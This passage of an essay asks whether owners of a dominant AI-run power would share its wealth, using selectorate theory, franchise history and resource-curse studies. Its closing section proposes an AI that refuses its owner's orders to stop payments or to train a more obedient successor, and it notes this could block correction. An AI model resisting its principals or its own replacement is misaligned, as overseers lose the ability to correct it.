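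The few supporters may not get much either. If the ruler can pick his 1,000 from a selectorate of a million, someone who helps a challenger to power has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of a lasting place in the new coalition. In a simple version of the theory, the challenger's offer of $1 million is then worth $1,000 on average, and the ruler can keep each supporter loyal by paying slightly more than that. That costs him about $1 million in total and leaves about $999 million to use as he likes.

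The ruler of a dominant power run by machines might need no supporters. Under selectorate theory, he would then have no selfish reason to pay anyone, but the theory doesn't cover what he would do with money he didn't need to stay in power. Bostrom's generous owner would be giving away that money, so the two arguments are compatible. On this theory, sharing would depend on the owner's character, and Bostrom explains why a fairly ordinary character might be enough.

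Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2010), in *Leader Survival, Revolutions and the Nature of Government Finance*, add the threat of revolution. A ruler can calm the public by providing more public goods, or he can take away the ones that help people organise, such as a free press and freedom of assembly. Taking them away also damages the economy, which hurts a ruler who relies on taxes much more than one who relies on oil or foreign aid.

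They tested this with data on national leaders and a score for the size of each leader's coalition. For leaders with the smallest coalitions, extra non-tax revenue worth 10% of GDP roughly halved the risk of losing power. Extra oil income of the same size cut the risk by about 20%, though the oil result was no longer statistically significant once they included foreign aid. Leaders with the largest coalitions gained no clear advantage from such income. The study measures how long leaders last rather than how much they share, but it supports the idea that money that doesn't depend on the public's work makes a narrow government safer.

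### Why a promise of money may not be enough

In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) argue that nineteenth-century elites gave poor people the vote rather than offering them money because the poor would not have believed the offer.

In one model, a rich elite governs, and the poor can seriously threaten revolution only in some years. The elite will pay to prevent a revolution in those years but has no reason to pay in quiet ones. Suppose it offers each poor person $1,000 during a year of unrest and promises the same every year after. If unrest returns one year in ten and the elite pays only then, each poor person can expect about $2,900 over 20 years. If the poor have the vote and can set taxes, they can collect the full $20,000. The elite has a commitment problem, because it will have no reason to keep its promise once the unrest ends. Giving up power is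 one way to solve it.

In the model, a rare threat of unrest pushes the elite to share power, because their promises are more credible when threats are frequent. If unrest returned nine years in ten, the promise would be worth about $18,100, and the poor might accept it without the vote. Acemoglu and Robinson suggest this may be why Germany, which had the most developed socialist party of the time, introduced a welfare state.

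Britain extended the vote in 1832, 1867 and 1884. Taxes rose from about 8% of national product in 1867 to 19% in 1927, and income inequality in England and Wales fell from a Gini coefficient of 0.63 in 1871 to 0.44 in 1901. Democratic Audit's *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation* cites reforms in Denmark, Belgium, Luxembourg and the Netherlands after the revolutions of 1848 in France and parts of Germany.

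This history has other explanations. Acemoglu and Robinson accept that changing values, competition between parties and pressure from the middle class probably contributed, especially to votes for women. *Dictatorship, Democratization, and Trade Policy* objects that before governments extended the vote, they lacked the means to redistribute much through taxes, so the elite could not have made the payments in the model. In 2018 the pair corrected the formal result on when elites choose each course, in *Why did the West Extend the Franchise? A Correction*, but the basic point about credibility doesn't depend on the exact threshold.

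People who fear a dominant power may soon lose the influence they still have, so the present may be like a year of unrest for them. On Acemoglu and Robinson's reasoning, they should use that influence to get a share of control instead of a promise of money. The objection about taxes suggests that they should also act early to set up a system for paying people, because an owner who never builds one has an easy excuse not to pay.

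But the model assumes that the elite cannot take the vote back, and a dominant power might be able to. The model also assumes that the elite care only about their own income, so they pay the poor nothing if the threat of revolution disappears for good before they have shared power.

### The intelligence curse

Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, apply similar reasoning to AI. Governments build schools and roads partly because educated, healthy people pay more tax, and companies treat staff well partly because they would struggle to replace them. Drago and Laine argue that once AI does the work, powerful people will get a better return from investing in AI than in the public. For example, parents may still want human teachers for their children, but the government will have less reason to fund the schools.

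Drago and Laine call this the intelligence curse, after the resource curse, the tendency of many countries rich in oil or minerals to remain poor or badly governed. A government can live on oil revenue without educating many of its citizens. Drago and Laine expect AI to be worse, because oil still needs people to manage it and will eventually run out, which gives oil states some reason to develop the rest of the economy.

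But oil states have differed widely in how they treat their people. Drago and Laine quote a comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Both countries were very poor in the 1970s, each then had a single autocrat for decades, and both later earned slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources. Deaths among young children in Oman fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while infant deaths in Equatorial Guinea fell only from 263 to 109.

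Eibl and Hertog explain Oman's generosity mainly by the threat of revolt. If they are right, Oman's example is little comfort, because AI surveillance and armed drones could remove that threat. But a ruler's character or ambition may also have mattered, and we can't tell how much from two countries. Qatar shows that a very rich government can still limit its generosity to a small group. It provides its citizens with free healthcare and education, but roughly nine in ten residents are foreigners, and most of them get a much smaller share of the country's gas wealth.

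A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *The Intelligence Curse* objects to another of its comparisons, between Norway and the Democratic Republic of the Congo, because the countries differ in too many other ways. The commenter also finds it implausible that AI would become capable of every job and then stop improving before it became dangerous in itself. This second objection to the scenario is fair, but the problem of incentives would remain for as long as people controlled the AI.

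### Does oil keep dictators in power?

Researchers have a much larger sample for testing whether oil wealth prevents democracy. Ross's review, *The Politics of the Resource Curse* (2013), found robust evidence that oil makes authoritarian governments last longer and increases some kinds of corruption. It also linked oil to violent conflict in some low- and middle-income countries.

Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, had reached the opposite conclusion about democracy. They argued that oil states differ from other countries in ways that earlier studies had not measured, and that these differences, rather than oil, might explain their politics. They therefore followed countries over time, using data from 1800 to 2006. Of 53 countries that relied on natural resources, they judged that 8 might be cursed, 19 looked blessed and 26 showed no clear pattern.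 They found no curse in their statistical tests either.

Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalyzed the same data and found that Haber and Menaldo's conclusion held only until the late 1970s. Until the 1970s, a few foreign companies took most of the profit from oil in poorer countries. Governments then seized the companies' assets or forced the companies to accept new contracts. Andersen and Ross cite an estimate that governments' share of oil profits rose from 50% in the early 1960s to 98% by 1974.

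Between 1940 and 1980, countries with and without oil became democratic at almost the same rate. From 1981 to 2002, countries without much oil did so more than twice as often as those that produced at least $100 of oil per person a year. When Andersen and Ross raised the dividing line to $500, the difference was fivefold. Oil states became slightly more democratic after the 1970s, but other countries moved much further toward democracy, so comparing oil states only with their own past made oil look harmless.

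The size of the effect is less certain. Andersen and Ross estimate that an extra $2,618 of oil income per person lowers a country's democracy score by about 1 point out of 100 over five years if they date the change to 1980, but by 4.7 points if they date it to 1984. In the countries it affects, oil accounts for about 3% to 4.5% of the changes in democracy over time. They believe these methods understate oil's influence, and they say they cannot prove that nationalisation caused the change.

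Andersen and Ross still seem to have the stronger case, since profits that went to foreign companies could hardly have paid for a dictator's police. Their account also suggests that the political effects of AI income will depend largely on whether it goes to one government, to a few companies or directly to the public.

### Norway and Alaska before the oil

The resource curse is mainly that oil helps dictatorships survive. Andersen and Ross note that other studies have found no average effect of oil on countries that are already democracies. Norway fits this pattern. When it discovered its first major oilfield in 1969, it had been a stable democracy since independence in 1905, with capable officials and little corruption. Alaska became a US state in 1959, nine years before its largest oilfield was discovered, so it already had an elected legislature and access to federal courts. A 2019 study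 by Masi and Ricciuti, cited by Drago and Laine, found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those with fairly strong democracies did not.

This is another reason to settle who controls AI wealth before it arrives. But Norway may be a poor guide to what happens when a government needs nobody. Most Norwegians kept their jobs and paid taxes, and their government still needed soldiers and officials who could refuse an illegal order. Alaska's government could not ignore the federal courts. Institutions in both places survived a large influx of money while people still had the means to defend them. A dominant power could have that kind of wealth without needing its people, and no country has been in that position.

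### What could hold the giver to the terms

Dividing control among several people or governments helps only if some of them would lose when the payments stopped. Shared kill switches, for instance, would protect the countries that held the keys, but those countries might all agree to stop paying everyone else. The recipients would need their own representatives, with enough votes to block a cancellation. That veto would have to cover both the bank account and the AI that makes the payments, or the other controllers could order the AI to stop paying.

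Giving people assets is safer than promising them an income, because the giver can stop paying by doing nothing but has to act to seize property. English history suggests that this protection is limited. Henry VIII closed the monasteries between 1536 and 1540 and took their land, and the Crown then sold much of it to nobles and gentry. When his Catholic daughter Mary I restored the Pope's authority in the 1550s, Parliament insisted that the new owners keep the land. The monks had also owned it lawfully, but the new owners were safer because many of them sat in Parliament and Mary needed their votes.

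Recipients would be safest with assets that gave them some power, such as their own computing hardware, energy supplies and AI systems that worked without the giver's help. Shares in the giver's company would protect them much less, since the giver could erase them from the register. But if people held enough hardware and AI to resist a seizure, the giver would no longer be a dominant power. Some of the new owners might also misuse what they had received.

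An AI system could also enforce the terms itself. If AI ran both the treasury and the army, its model specification could require it to keep paying people and to refuse any order to cancel the payments or train a more obedient successor. The owner could not then stop the payments even if he wanted to, which is a tighter commitment than any past elite could make. His promise could therefore remain credible in Acemoglu and Robinson's quiet years.

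For this to work, the AI would have to be aligned, and nobody could keep a secret copy that followed different rules. The recipients would need auditors they trusted to check both. Someone would also have to decide how the terms could be changed. A rule that gave everyone an equal share, for example, could become absurd if somebody created a trillion digital people who each counted as a recipient. A rule the owner could amend alone would protect nobody, but banning amendments might make a mistake permanent. Requiring the consent of both the owner and the recipients' representatives would allow corrections without letting the owner act alone, provided the owner couldn't choose the representatives.

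An AI that could permanently refuse its owner's orders would hold some control itself. If its developers had misjudged its aims, the power to refuse, meant to protect the payments, could stop anyone from correcting the AI. Limiting it to refusing orders that broke the sharing agreement would reduce this danger but leave the owner more room to evade the terms.

A generous owner might accept such limits even after winning, to protect people in case he later changes his mind or a less generous successor takes over.
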